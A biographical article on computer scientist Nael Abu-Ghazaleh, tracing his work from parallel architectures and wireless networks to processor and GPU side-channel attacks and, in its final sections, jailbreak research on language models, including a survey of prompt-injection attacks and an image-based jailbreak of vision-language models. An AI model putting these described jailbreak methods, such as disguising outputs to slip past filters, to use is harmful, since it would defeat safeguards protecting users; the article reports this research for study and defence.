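# Nael Abu-Ghazaleh: from hardware security to adversarial research on language models

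## Education, university posts and early research

Nael Abu-Ghazaleh is a professor of computer science and engineering and of electrical and computer engineering at the University of California, Riverside. He works mainly on computer security, particularly that of processors and graphics chips, and since 2023 he has also studied how the safety training of language models fails. IEEE's short biography, *Nael Abu-Ghazaleh*, credits him with more than 250 papers and several new attacks on processors and graphics chips. He disclosed the attacks to companies including Intel, AMD, ARM, Apple, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, and the disclosures led to patches and product changes.

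Abu-Ghazaleh turned to security fairly late. His dblp bibliography starts in 1994, and its first entry on leaks from processors dates from 2010. Between those years, he published mostly on parallel computers, simulation and wireless networks.

### Three universities

Abu-Ghazaleh's earliest clearly documented post is at the University of Cincinnati. *Models for Control Unit Synchronization on Shared Control Architectures* (1998) lists the university's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering and Computer Science as the address for both him and his co-author, Philip Wilsey. Wilsey also co-wrote the 1994 papers, so Abu-Ghazaleh may well have been a doctoral student there, but the address does not establish that he earned a degree.

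He then taught at the State University of New York at Binghamton. His page on Academic Tree, a user-edited genealogy of researchers, lists six doctoral students who finished there between 2006 and 2014. The first of them, Sameer Tilak, was already publishing with him in 2001, so Abu-Ghazaleh probably arrived at Binghamton between 1998 and 2001.

The move to Riverside is harder to date. He had moved by the time of UC Riverside's 2017–18 General Catalog, which lists him among the computer engineering faculty with a joint appointment in the two departments. The last Binghamton doctorate, in 2014, is only weak evidence that he was still there that year, since students often finish after a supervisor has left. The catalog prints "Ph.D." after his name without a university or year, and the IEEE biography omits his degrees, his ranks at Binghamton and the date of the move.

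### Shared control

His first research problem was how to make processors do different work when they all receive the same instructions. In a SIMD machine (single instruction, multiple data), one control unit broadcasts each instruction to many simple processors, called processing elements, which carry it out at the same time on their own data. This design saves hardware because the elements need no control logic of their own. It works well when every element has to do the same thing, but is inefficient when a program branches. If half the elements need a sequence of 30 instructions and the other half need a different sequence of 50, the control unit has to broadcast one sequence and then the other. At one instruction per cycle, this takes 80 cycles, with half the elements idle at any time.

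Interpretation is one way around this. Each element stores its own program as if it were data, and the control unit loops through the possible instructions. An element acts when its next instruction comes up and waits the rest of the time. This waiting wastes a lot of time, and much of Abu-Ghazaleh's early work with Wilsey, from 1994 to 1997, concerned which instructions to issue and when.

Shared control changed the hardware instead. Abu-Ghazaleh and Wilsey described it in *Shared Control Supporting Control Parallelism using a SIMD-like Architecture*, presented at the Euro-Par conference in 1998. In their design, the machine broadcasts the control signals for all its instructions in every cycle, and each element picks up the signals for the instruction its own program has reached. In the example above, the two halves could run side by side and finish in about 50 cycles, the length of the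 longer sequence, plus any time lost waiting.

Most of the difficulty is that instructions can differ in length, so an element that is ready for a multiplication may have to wait until the unit in charge of multiplications can start a new one. The 1998 journal paper was about this synchronization. The Euro-Par paper set out other design trade-offs and compared the performance of SharC, a design with both modes, with that of a plain SIMD machine. Abu-Ghazaleh and Wilsey (2001) gave a fuller account in the journal article *The shared control parallel architecture model*. The subject does not appear in his publications after 2002. Modern graphics chips have the same underlying problem, since they run groups of threads in lockstep and lose time when the threads in a group take different branches.

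### Simulation and wireless networks

He worked on parallel simulation for much longer, starting in his Cincinnati years and still publishing on it in 2019. A discrete-event simulator models a system, such as a road network, as a list of time-stamped events and processes them in order. Dividing the model among several processors can speed this up, but one processor may reach simulated noon while another is still at eleven and about to send it a message. Several of his papers concern Time Warp, a method in which each processor saves its state and runs ahead despite this risk. If a message arrives for a time it has already simulated, the processor rolls back to a saved state, cancels the messages it should not have sent, and continues from there.

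Saved states fill up memory, so the simulator has to work out which ones no rollback can ever need, a task called fossil collection. Abu-Ghazaleh, Wilsey and Christopher Young published an algorithm for it in 1998. Cancelled messages also waste network capacity, and in 2002 Abu-Ghazaleh and Ranjit Noronha used programmable network cards to cancel them early.

At Binghamton he worked mostly on wireless networks. An early paper with Tom Goff and others, published at the MobiCom conference in 2001, dealt with ad hoc networks, in which devices relay each other's messages without a base station. Routes break when devices move, and the usual protocols looked for a new route only after the old one had failed. The paper's "preemptive routing" starts the search earlier, when a weakening signal suggests that a link is about to fail.

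Abu-Ghazaleh next worked on sensor networks, which are made of many small battery-powered devices that measure their surroundings and report by radio. He then wrote a long series of papers on wireless interference with the students Vinay Kolar and Saquib Razak. Wireless devices commonly listen before they transmit, but two senders that cannot detect each other can still transmit at once, and their signals then collide at a receiver between them. The papers modelled how such neighbouring links affect one another. With Vikram Munishwar, he studied where to point the cameras in a camera network to cover the most targets. He co-edited the proceedings of MSWiM, a symposium on modelling wireless systems, each year from 2006 to 2009. Binghamton University's computer science department lists a United States patent of his with Michael Lewis and the former student Weishuai Yang, his co-authors on grid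 computing.

Some of this was security research. A 2005 paper and a 2007 follow-up dealt with how to keep routing in sensor networks reliable when a device deliberately reported a false location. In 2006 he, Ke Liu and Adnan Majeed proposed a radio protocol to resist traffic analysis, in which an eavesdropper learns from the pattern of transmissions without reading their contents. His later attacks on processors also work by deducing secrets from by-products such as timing.

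### The turn to hardware security

Abu-Ghazaleh wrote the 2010 paper, "A Predictive Model for Cache-Based Side Channels in Multicore and Multithreaded Microprocessors", with Leonid Domnitser and Dmitry Ponomarev. Ponomarev, a computer architect at Binghamton, first appears as a co-author that year, on this paper and one about parallel simulation. The two have kept working together since Abu-Ghazaleh left for Riverside. Their most recent joint paper listed in dblp, from 2024, is about caches that do not leak.

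Sorting his conference papers by title shows how gradual the turn was.

| Year | Conference papers | Wireless and sensor networks | Parallel simulation | Hardware security | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2011 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2012 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2013 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2014 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2015 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

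Hardware security accounts for a minority of his papers until 2015, though the numbers are small and a few papers could be classified differently. Most of his security papers up to 2014 propose defences. These include a cache that no single program can monopolize, a way to stop attackers from stringing together fragments of a program's own code, and hardware that isolates sensitive software from the rest of the machine. Most of the attacks he became known for came later.

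### Riverside: posts, honours and students

At Riverside, he later ran the computer engineering program. The 2017–18 catalog still lists Walid Najjar as its director. A later profile, IEEE Computer Society's *Nael Abu-Ghazaleh*, calls Abu-Ghazaleh the director, while the university's news item about his mentoring award calls him the chair.

ACM, the Association for Computing Machinery, named Abu-Ghazaleh to its 2020 class of Distinguished Members for "Outstanding Scientific Contributions to Computing". In the university's January 2021 report on the award, *Nael Abu-Ghazaleh made ACM Distinguished Member* (Ober, 2021), he credited "the amazing creativity and hard work of my students and collaborators". He was a Distinguished Visitor, or touring lecturer, for the IEEE Computer Society from 2021 to 2023. He is also in the hall of fame for frequent authors at MICRO, a leading conference on processor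 design. He had twelve papers there between 2014 and 2023, on graphics chips and hardware for graph processing as well as security. In 2024 he co-edited the proceedings of ASPLOS, another of the main architecture conferences.

The mentoring award, also from 2021, was Riverside's campus-wide Doctoral Dissertation Faculty Award, for which students, alumni and colleagues nominated him. The committee found the recommendations "uniformly outstanding", according to UC Riverside's notice, *Computer science professor earns campus-wide UCR Doctoral Dissertation Faculty Award*, which also highlights his mentoring of many women in a field that has few. His former doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers have gone to Carnegie Mellon, UC San Diego, the University of New Hampshire and George Mason University, and to companies including Google, Cisco, Intel and IBM. Many of his papers have a student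 as first author.

### Concepts behind the later work

A processor's instruction set defines what each instruction does. Its *microarchitecture* is the internal design that carries out the instructions, including caches and predictors, and is not directly visible to programs. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A predictor guesses which way a program will branch so that the processor can start on the next instructions early. Running instructions before it is certain that the program needs them is called *speculative execution*. Like Time Warp, it proceeds on a guess and undoes the work if the guess was wrong. In a processor, this restores the program's results but can leave traces in the cache.

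Programs cannot read those traces directly, but they can time their own memory accesses. Data in the cache arrives in a few processor cycles, while data from main memory can take hundreds. So a spy program can fill part of the cache with its own data, let a victim program run, and then time how long its data takes to load. A slow access means the victim has used that part of the cache. If the victim's memory accesses depend on a secret, such as the bits of an encryption key, the timings reveal part of the secret. Such a measurable by-product is called a *side channel*.

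A *covert channel* can use the same mechanism, but with both programs cooperating. The sender displaces the receiver's data to send a 1 and leaves it in place to send a 0, and the receiver reads the message by timing its access to that data. This matters when the two programs are supposed to be isolated from each other, for example because one holds private data and only the other has internet access.

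An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. If a model f classifies an image x correctly, the attacker looks for a change δ, small enough to escape notice, that makes f assign x + δ to a different class. With access to the model's internals, this is fairly mechanical. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the score for the wrong class, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises that score, and repeats. The input need not be an image. In one of the lectures that the IEEE Computer Society advertised, Abu-Ghazaleh's first example was malicious software altered to evade a detector in the processor.

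A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns from an enormous amount of text, some of it dangerous, so it can often produce dangerous text. *Safety alignment* is further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but it does not necessarily remove what the model learned before. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a safety-aligned model give an answer it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a request presented as fiction, and others are near-gibberish strings found by computer search. Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. This rate depends a good deal on who or what judges the outputs.

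A *vision-language model* takes both images and text as input. A component called the *vision encoder* turns the image into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the numbers that represent the words of the prompt. The nudge-and-repeat method for adversarial examples needs small changes, which an attacker can make to a pixel but not to a word, because a word can only be swapped for another word.

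## Attacks on real processors and early work on machine learning

Most of the attacks that made Abu-Ghazaleh known in computer security date from 2018. That January, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, which read secret data through speculative execution, and chip makers spent the following months working on patches. His group had already worked with the predictors that steer speculation. In 2016, he, Ponomarev and Dmitry Evtyushkin used one to find where a victim's code was in memory, a location that operating systems randomize to make attacks harder.

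### The branch predictor as a side channel

A branch predictor predicts whether a program will jump at a given point and, if so, where to. Earlier side-channel attacks targeted the table of destinations. *BranchScope* (Evtyushkin, Riley and colleagues, 2018) instead attacked the part that predicts whether the program will jump.

In its simplest form, this part keeps a small counter for each branch, with four states from "strongly not taken" to "strongly taken". The counter moves up one step when the program jumps and down one step when it does not. Programs on the same core share the counters, and a branch's address determines which counter it uses, so a spy program can include a branch that shares a counter with one in the victim. The spy sets the counter to a known state, lets the victim run its branch once, and then times its own. A wrong guess slows the processor, so the timing reveals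 the counter's new state. From that, the spy can tell which way the victim's branch went and, if the branch depended on a bit of a secret key, the value of that bit.

Intel's predictors are more complicated than this, and their layout is secret. They combine the simple counters with a second mechanism that uses the recent history of branches. But the researchers found that the processors fall back on the simple counters for branches they have not executed recently, and that a spy program can force this by first running a long stretch of random branches. The attacker does not need to know how the second mechanism works.

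The attack worked on three generations of Intel processor (Sandy Bridge, Haswell and Skylake), with an error rate below 1%. It also worked against SGX, Intel's system of protected memory regions, called enclaves, that even the operating system cannot read. Error rates there ranged from 0.003% to 0.73%, partly because an attacker who controls the operating system can limit interference from other programs. However, the enclave figures come from a covert channel, in which a program inside the enclave sent the bits on purpose. The researchers only outlined attacks on programs that do not leak data on purpose, namely encryption code that branches on key bits and a common image decoder. The spy program also has to share a core with the victim program, slow the victim down and trigger the targeted code.

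ServeTheHome's *Branchscope Intel Security Vulnerability Revealed* noted that the team seemed to have disclosed the flaw to Intel properly. Programmers can protect their own software by removing branches that depend on secrets. This doesn't prevent covert channels, because the two programs involved are designed to cooperate. Stopping those channels requires new hardware, such as a separate branch predictor for enclaves.

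### Speculation through the return stack

In the original form of Spectre, the attacker trains the predictor so that the processor, while executing the victim's code, runs ahead past a check and reads memory the check should have protected. The processor then undoes this work, but it leaves a trace in the cache that depends on the secret value, so the attacker can recover the value by timing memory accesses.

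The early defences concentrated on branch prediction. Koruyeh, Khasawneh and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Returns! Speculation Attacks using the Return Stack Buffer*, showed that attackers can also exploit function returns, in an attack they named SpectreRSB. When a program calls a function, the processor stores the return address on a small internal stack, typically with room for 16 entries. When the function ends, the processor continues from the address at the top of this stack without waiting for the true return address, which may take several hundred cycles to arrive from memory. The two addresses normally match, but a program can change the one in memory without changing the internal stack, and entries from one program can remain when another takes over the core. The processor then speculatively runs code at the stale address, which an attacker may have chosen.

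This was a problem for retpoline, a widely used defence against Spectre that replaces vulnerable jumps with returns and assumes that attackers cannot tamper with the return stack.

Koruyeh and colleagues tested two patched Intel machines, a Xeon and a Core i7 of the Skylake generation, and how much they managed to show varies a lot by scenario:

- An attack within a single process worked, but they thought it unlikely to be practical.
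- An attack between two cooperating threads worked too.
- An attack on an SGX enclave got past every patch on the machine.
- They had not completed an attack from one process on another, which would matter most for shared cloud servers.
- An attack on the operating system's kernel needed a kernel module that they had written themselves, with one of the processor's protections turned off. They called a real version "difficult, if not impossible".

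The researchers' conclusion that SpectreRSB "bypasses all published defenses against Spectre" is too strong. A patch called RSB refilling puts harmless addresses on the return stack whenever the processor switches into the kernel, and the paper's table shows that it blocks four of six attack variants. The patch was made to fix a different problem, and only Core i7 processors from Skylake onwards had it, not the Xeons that run most Intel-based cloud servers. The researchers urged Intel to extend it to all its processors. They reported the attack to Intel, AMD and ARM, although they had not tested AMD's or ARM's processors, which also have return stacks.

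*ret2spec* (2018), by another group, independently reported the same weakness. It says that disclosure began in April 2018 and that it was submitted before Koruyeh and colleagues submitted their paper. It also took the attack within a single process further, describing how code inside a web browser's sandbox could read arbitrary memory. Koruyeh and colleagues had doubted that sandboxed code could manipulate the stack in the necessary way.

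### Two redesigns of speculation

Each of these patches blocks only one route of attack. A month before the SpectreRSB paper, *SafeSpec* (Khasawneh, Evtyushkin and colleagues, 2018) proposed a processor in which wrong guesses leave nothing behind in the cache. The design holds speculatively loaded data in a separate temporary store. If the processor completes the instruction that loaded the data, it moves the data to the cache. Otherwise, it deletes the data. The design handles the TLBs, which cache memory address translations, the same way. An attacker can still make the processor read a secret, but can no longer retrieve it through the cache.

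SafeSpec stops both Spectre and Meltdown if it waits until an instruction completes before moving its data. If it moves the data as soon as the processor has confirmed the branches leading up to the instruction, it stops Spectre but not Meltdown, which does not depend on the processor guessing a branch wrongly.

The temporary store can also create a new leak if it is small, because an instruction that the processor is about to cancel can fill it and measurably delay a neighbouring instruction that survives. The researchers prevented this by making the store so large that it can never fill. That takes extra area equal to 17% of the cache design they compared it with, and 26% extra power. A store sized for ordinary programs would need only 2% and 3%, but an attacker might be able to fill it. On a standard set of benchmark programs, the protected processor was about 3% faster than the unprotected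 one, because the store works as additional cache, which the unprotected processor did not get.

*SPECCFI* (Koruyeh, Shirazi and colleagues, 2019) restricts where speculative execution can go. It builds on control-flow integrity, a protection that Windows, Android and some processors were already adopting. The compiler labels the places in the program that each computed jump may legitimately reach. Normally the processor checks the label when it carries out the jump. With SpecCFI, it also checks the label when it predicts the jump's destination, and if the labels do not match, it waits for the true destination before going on. For returns, SpecCFI keeps a protected stack that separates completed calls from speculative ones, which stops SpectreRSB.

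The average slowdown was less than 1.9%. Halting speculation at every computed jump and return slowed the programs by an average of 39% when the hardware did it and 48% when the compiler did. With a lighter kind of barrier, the slowdowns were about 19% and 23%. These averages leave out 8 of the 23 benchmark programs because they contained Fortran code that the researchers could not compile.

SpecCFI does not stop the original Spectre attack on its own, because both paths after a bounds check are legitimate. The researchers meant it to work alongside other defences. Its protection against the attacks it does cover depends on how finely it labels legitimate destinations. When all of them shared a single label, as in Intel's version of control-flow integrity, the standard C library contained 314 code fragments of a kind that one Spectre-style attack needs, compared with one fragment under finer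 labels.

A few days before the researchers submitted the paper, Intel published plans for a similar check on speculative jumps, though not on returns. The researchers took this as a sign that their idea was practical. They described the two efforts as concurrent, so Intel's plans are not evidence that it adopted their design.

Both speed results come from MARSSx86, a program that simulates a processor cycle by cycle, set up to resemble a Skylake. A simulator suits this kind of comparison because researchers can change one feature and leave the rest alone. They can also run known attacks on it, and both designs stopped the ones they tried. But a simulator includes only what somebody put into it, and side channels tend to turn up in parts that designers had not considered. The SafeSpec team could not get attacks through the TLBs to work in the simulator, so the claim that SafeSpec blocks them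 is based on reasoning about the design. Their model also left out multithreaded programs and the hardware that prefetches data. SafeSpec does not protect the branch predictor, so it would not stop BranchScope.

For SpecCFI, the researchers also built the main circuits into an open-source version of Intel's 486 processor. The circuits increased the processor's area by 0.1% and its power use by 0.4%. This is better evidence that the circuits are small than a simulation could give, but a 486 is much simpler than a modern processor that runs instructions out of order.

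### Graphics chips

In 2017, Abu-Ghazaleh, Khaled Khasawneh and Hoda Naghibijouybari built covert channels between cooperating programs on a graphics chip, or GPU. Spying on a program that does not cooperate is harder on a GPU than on an ordinary processor, because a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and it is hard to tell which of them caused a change in the cache.

Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018), in *Rendered Insecure*, got around this with coarser measurements. Any program could check how much GPU memory was free, or read the performance counters, which count events such as memory reads to help programmers speed up their code. The researchers recorded how these numbers changed while a victim program ran on the same Nvidia GPU, and trained a classifier to identify which of 200 popular websites someone was visiting. Its accuracy was about 90% using the memory readings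 and 93% using the counters.

The spy could also time keystrokes in a password box, usually to within a few milliseconds. The university described this as the ability to "steal passwords" in the subtitle of its announcement, *New attacks on graphics processors endanger user privacy* (Ober, 2018). These timings can narrow down guesses at the password, but they do not reveal it.

In the neural-network experiment, the victim was a benchmark program that trains a small network. The researchers varied its input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons, and the spy program identified the size with 88.6% precision. They described this as reconstructing the network's "internal structure", which oversells the result. The spy recovered only the size of the input layer, not the weights, which hold what the network has learned. Still, the attack leaked part of the network's design from one program to another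 on a shared chip, and companies treat such designs as trade secrets.

The team reported all its findings to Nvidia and sent drafts to AMD and Intel. It understood that Nvidia would publish a patch letting system administrators block ordinary programs from the performance counters. The defences the team tested applied to the memory readings. When it limited how often a program could request these readings, the classifier was still about 40% precise on 50 websites. Rounding the readings to the nearest 8 megabytes reduced precision to about 7%.

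Nvidia released the patch but made it optional. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *NVBleed* that the big cloud companies let customers install any version of the driver, so an attacker can go back to an old one and read the counters again.

*NVBleed* describes attacks through NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in the same server. One program's traffic slows another's down, and some counters show the combined traffic of every program on the link. On an eight-GPU server with Nvidia P100s and on Google Cloud machines with V100s, a spy program could tell which of 18 applications was running and which of 50 cartoon characters someone was rendering in Blender, a 3D graphics program. The best F1 scores, which penalize both misses and false alarms, were about 98% for the applications and 92% for the characters. Using timing alone, the spy program could still identify the characters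 with a score of over 83%.

In the oddest result, a victim's traffic showed up in the counters of a GPU in another virtual machine, one of the walled-off computers that a cloud company rents out. The two virtual machines were not exchanging data, yet the spy identified the characters with a score of 88.6%. Zhang and colleagues set up both machines themselves inside one Google instance, so they showed that the hardware leaks but relied on earlier studies for the claim that an attacker can get placed next to a chosen victim. According to them, timing does not leak between virtual machines, so properly blocking the counters should stop this attack. They did not test the newer NVLink in Nvidia's A100.

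A second paper from 2025, *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues), describes how a defense against Rowhammer can leak information. Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips in which reading one row of cells over and over can flip bits in the rows next to it. Newer chips defend against it by counting how often programs open rows in each bank of memory. At one threshold the chip refreshes the rows at risk, and at a higher one it blocks the whole bank for a while. Because all programs using a bank share its count, a spy program can bring the count close to the threshold and learn from the delays how busy the other programs are.

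They tested four Nvidia GeForce cards of three models, with memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The covert channel carried more than 50 kilobytes per second through each bank, with 0.03% errors, compared with roughly 9 kilobytes per second in *NVBleed*. Attacks that spied on applications and on Blender characters scored 95% and 98%. An attacker could also deliberately block banks and slow other programs by a factor of 4.8 on average. The standards for DDR5 and for the high-bandwidth memory in data-center GPUs include the same defence, so those may also leak, though the researchers demonstrated the leak only on GDDR6 and on one chip with LPDDR5.

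Other groups have flipped bits in GPU memory, which none of this work does. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do so on an Nvidia GPU, in *GPUHammer*, and their demonstration made a neural network less accurate. Hu, Brown and colleagues later observed in *GDDRHammer* that the attack had produced only eight flips on a single card. The attacks have since become stronger. In 2026 TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* described GPUThor, the third attack in eighteen months from broadly the same group as GPUHammer. It gets past an older Rowhammer defence on Nvidia's workstation GPUs by accessing memory in an irregular pattern.

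### Malware detectors and image classifiers

In the GPU papers, attackers mostly use machine learning as a tool. Abu-Ghazaleh had studied it as a target the year before, in work on malware detectors that some researchers had proposed building into the processor. Such a detector watches what a program does, such as how often it uses each kind of instruction or how far apart its memory accesses are, rather than what its code looks like. A classifier then decides whether the behaviour looks malicious. In *RHMD* (2017), Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues asked whether malware could learn to avoid detection and what a defender could do about it.

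They collected 3,000 malicious Windows programs and 554 ordinary ones, and used 60% of each to train six detectors. The attacker first copies the detector by running programs on a machine that has a similar one, recording its verdicts, and training a classifier to give the same verdicts, whether or not they are correct. The attacker can also discover hidden settings this way. The target detector examined programs in stretches of 10,000 instructions, and the copies matched it best when they used the same length.

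An attacker with a good copy of the detector can add harmless instructions to the malware until the copy stops flagging it, and the real detector will usually miss it too. Retraining simple detectors on the disguised malware helped only when it made them worse at catching ordinary malware. Retraining worked better for neural networks, but the attacker could copy and evade the retrained version too.

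The proposed defence, RHMD, switches at random between several different detectors. Suppose there are two, each in use half the time, and they disagree about 20% of programs. For those programs the verdict is random, so any fixed copy will get half of them wrong, or 10% of all programs, however much data the attacker collects. Using more detectors, and more varied ones, makes copying harder. Khasawneh and colleagues supported this with experiments and learning theory. They assumed that the attacker needs the malware to run at a reasonable speed, and acknowledged that malware hiding an occasional instruction in a mostly normal program would escape any detector of this type.

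*Defensive Approximation* (2020), which Abu-Ghazaleh co-wrote, applies a related idea to adversarial examples. It replaces the exact multiplication circuits in an image classifier with approximate ones, which make small errors but use less energy. An attacker usually develops an adversarial image on one copy of a model and then uses it on another. The change to the image is just enough to push it over the boundary between two classes. The multiplication errors shift that boundary slightly, so many of the images fail to fool the approximate classifier. This classifier is about as accurate as the exact one on normal images and needs no retraining.

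Against strong attacks using adversarial images carried over from another model, robustness rose by up to 99% for LeNet-5 and up to 87% for AlexNet, with energy savings of up to 50%. These are best-case figures, and both networks are small and old. An attacker with direct access to the approximate classifier would be a harder test, because the attack could be optimized to account for the classifier's errors. *Defending with Errors* (2022) develops the same design and reports power reductions of 50% to 88%.

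By July 2023, when he gave the online IEEE talk *Security challenges and opportunities at the Intersection of Architecture and ML/AI* (2023), Abu-Ghazaleh was presenting this as a field of its own. According to the talk's abstract, machine learning has changed computer systems both as a heavy workload that needs new hardware and as a source of algorithms that help run the hardware. His papers already included an attack on each, with the spy program that inferred the size of a neural network on a shared GPU and the malware that evaded a learned detector. Also in 2023, he and his colleagues turned to models that take both images and text.

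## Tests of language models with Yue Dong and students

### How the collaboration began

Yue Dong joined Riverside as an assistant professor in January 2023, soon after finishing her doctorate at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. She works on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Much of her earlier research was on summarizing text and keeping generated text factually accurate, according to *Yue Dong*, a profile by the computing-education alliance CAHSI.

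Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh have jointly supervised a doctoral student, Erfan Shayegani, since summer 2023, according to the UCR NLP Lab, which Dong directs. Shayegani was already in his second year in February 2024, when Dong announced his summer internship on her website, so he must have started at Riverside before she did. In July 2023 he co-authored a paper with Abu-Ghazaleh, but not Dong, about storing hidden data in machine-learning models. Later that month the three posted their first joint paper, which dblp lists under its original title, "Plug and Pray". So Shayegani probably worked with Abu-Ghazaleh first and then connected the two professors, though it isn't clear who suggested the project.

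The slides for a tutorial they gave in 2024 label each presenter by field. Abu-Ghazaleh is "Security", Dong is "NLP" and Shayegani is "Security+NLP".

### A survey of attacks and defences

In October 2023 the group posted *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023), a long review that sorts other people's attacks on language models along five dimensions.

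| Dimension | Main options |
|---|---|
| Kind of system | A text-only model, a model that also takes images or other media, or a larger system built around a model |
| Where the malicious input enters | The user's prompt, documents or web pages the model retrieves, or the training data |
| The attacker's access | The whole model ("white box"), only its inputs and outputs ("black box"), or something in between |
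| Type of attack | Mainly prompt injection, which makes the model produce an output the attacker chose, and context contamination, which makes later harmful outputs more likely |
| Goal | Control what the model writes, break its safety alignment, or make its answers worse |

One of the survey's examples is a shopping assistant in a web browser. A dishonest seller hides adversarial text or images in a product page, and the assistant becomes more likely to recommend the product. The malicious input enters through a retrieved page, and the attacker's goal is to control the output. The user is the victim, not the attacker as in a jailbreak. Describing an attack by what the attacker can reach and what they want is a practice from computer security, where researchers call such a description a threat model.

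The survey is fairly pessimistic about defences. It covers six kinds of defence against text attacks: changing the model's settings, auditing its behaviour, filtering its inputs and outputs, training on human feedback, hiring people to attack it before release, and training it on adversarial examples. It calls filtering "somewhat limited", because filters flag harmless text and miss subtle attacks. An attacker can also ask the model to disguise its answer so that the attacker can decode it but the filter doesn't recognize it. Shayegani and colleagues compared this to a covert channel, with the model as the sender. They considered it an open question whether adversarial training could ever protect a model against every attack.

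They also cited a theoretical result by Wolf and others. Under its assumptions, if safety training makes a bad behaviour rarer but doesn't reduce its probability to zero, there is still a prompt that brings it out. The prompt that the theorem guarantees will work is longer for rarer behaviours.

The survey found no established defences for models that take images. It suggested some developed for image classifiers, such as removing noise from the input, and recommended combining several.

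The survey and the conference tutorial seem to have been developed together. In the month the survey appeared, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted the tutorial for its 2024 meeting, and the survey's abstract directs readers to the tutorial slides. Fu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) presented the tutorial, *Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks*, in Bangkok on August 11. All six of the survey's authors took part, along with two more Riverside students. The tutorial's abstract closely follows the survey's plan, covering text-only models, models with images, larger systems, and then causes and defences.

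### Harmful content in an image

The collaboration's best-known paper is *Jailbreak in Pieces* (2023), first posted as "Plug and Pray". In it, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh found that safety alignment trained on text failed when the harmful content arrived through an image. The text of the request was innocuous, and the image looked harmless to a person.

The attacker needed access only to the vision encoder. Other groups were attacking vision-language models through images at about the same time, but their methods required access to the whole model, including the language model's internals. Developers often take a public vision encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, and connect it to a language model without changing it. An attacker can therefore study the encoder even if the developer keeps the rest of the system secret.

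The researchers tested two open models, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, on eight categories of content that OpenAI prohibited, including violence, harassment and self-harm. They compared four variants of the attack, making 6,400 queries in all. Three human judges decided whether each output was harmful.

The best variant succeeded in 87% of attempts on LLaVA and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, averaged over the eight categories. Two others came close, at 85% on LLaVA and 60% to 61% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. The fourth succeeded in under 1% of attempts on both models. The written requests were equally innocuous in every variant, so the fourth variant's failure means they can't have produced the harmful answers by themselves. The results table doesn't show how often the two models refused the same harmful requests in plain text, so it is hard to say how much protection the image removed.

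According to Shayegani and colleagues, LLaMA-Adapter V2's figure was lower because it was much worse at understanding images, not because it was safer. They put this weakness down to a smaller set of captioned training images and a missing training stage. An attack that relies on the model recognizing what is in an image will often fail on a model that recognizes little, so a better model of the same design might well have been easier to attack. They saw the same gap in a second experiment, in which a third party's image added unwanted content to the answer to an innocent request, such as a request for a cover letter. The best variant worked 81% of the time on LLaVA and 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. In some of the failures, LLaMA-Adapter V2 ignored the image, and in others it ignored the request and only described the image.

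The paper is inconsistent about the judges. According to its main text, three volunteers labelled the outputs without seeing the inputs, but according to an appendix, the authors did all the labelling because so much of the material was disturbing. Both could be true if the three volunteers were the three authors. But under the appendix's rules, an output counted only if it directly answered the request, and a judge would need to see the request to decide that. The judges agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They could still have shared a bias, though bias alone probably wouldn't produce the gap between 1% and 87%.

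### How precise the figures are

Each cell of the results table gives the success rate for one model, one category of harm and one variant of the attack. Each category had eight images, two for each of the four variants. The researchers paired each image with two written requests and ran every pair 25 times, so each cell covers 2 × 2 × 25 = 100 trials.

The standard error of a success rate p over 100 independent trials is √(p(1 − p)/100). The best variant's reported success rate on LLaVA in the self-harm category is 74%, which would have a standard error of 4.4 percentage points and a 95% margin of error of about ±9 points.

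But the trials are not independent. The 25 repeats of a pair differ only in the randomness of the model's output, so they measure how consistently the model responds to that pair and give no information about how it would respond to a third image. If repeats of the same pair have a correlation of ρ, 100 trials are equivalent to only 100/(1 + 24ρ) independent ones. With an illustrative ρ of 0.2, that is about 17 trials, and the margin grows to ±21 points. If each pair either always worked or never did, the cell would contain only four independent results.

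So the table can't support fine comparisons between categories, such as whether LLaVA was weaker on violence than on harassment. The averages are much more reliable, since each covers 800 trials and 16 images. Even so, the best variant beat the next best by only 2 points on LLaVA and 2.5 on LLaMA-Adapter V2, and both differences are within about 1.2 standard errors even if every trial was independent. The paper describes this variant as more successful than the others, but the success rates alone don't establish that. The scores that automated toxicity detectors gave to LLaMA-Adapter V2's outputs provide some better evidence. For example, Google's Perspective tool scored the best variant at 47 and the next at 36.

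The 24-point gap between the two models is too large to explain this way, and it appears in all eight categories. In another test, with requests adapted from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, success rates ranged from 77% to 98% on LLaVA and from 49% to 82% on LLaMA-Adapter V2.

### Reception

The paper won a best-paper award at the Southern California NLP Symposium in November 2023. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, then chose it as a "spotlight" for 2024, a distinction given to about 5% of the 7,262 submissions. By June 2026 other papers had cited it more than 348 times, according to the university's report on an award to Shayegani (Danelski, 2026, *AI consortium names UCR doctoral student as a 'rising star'*).

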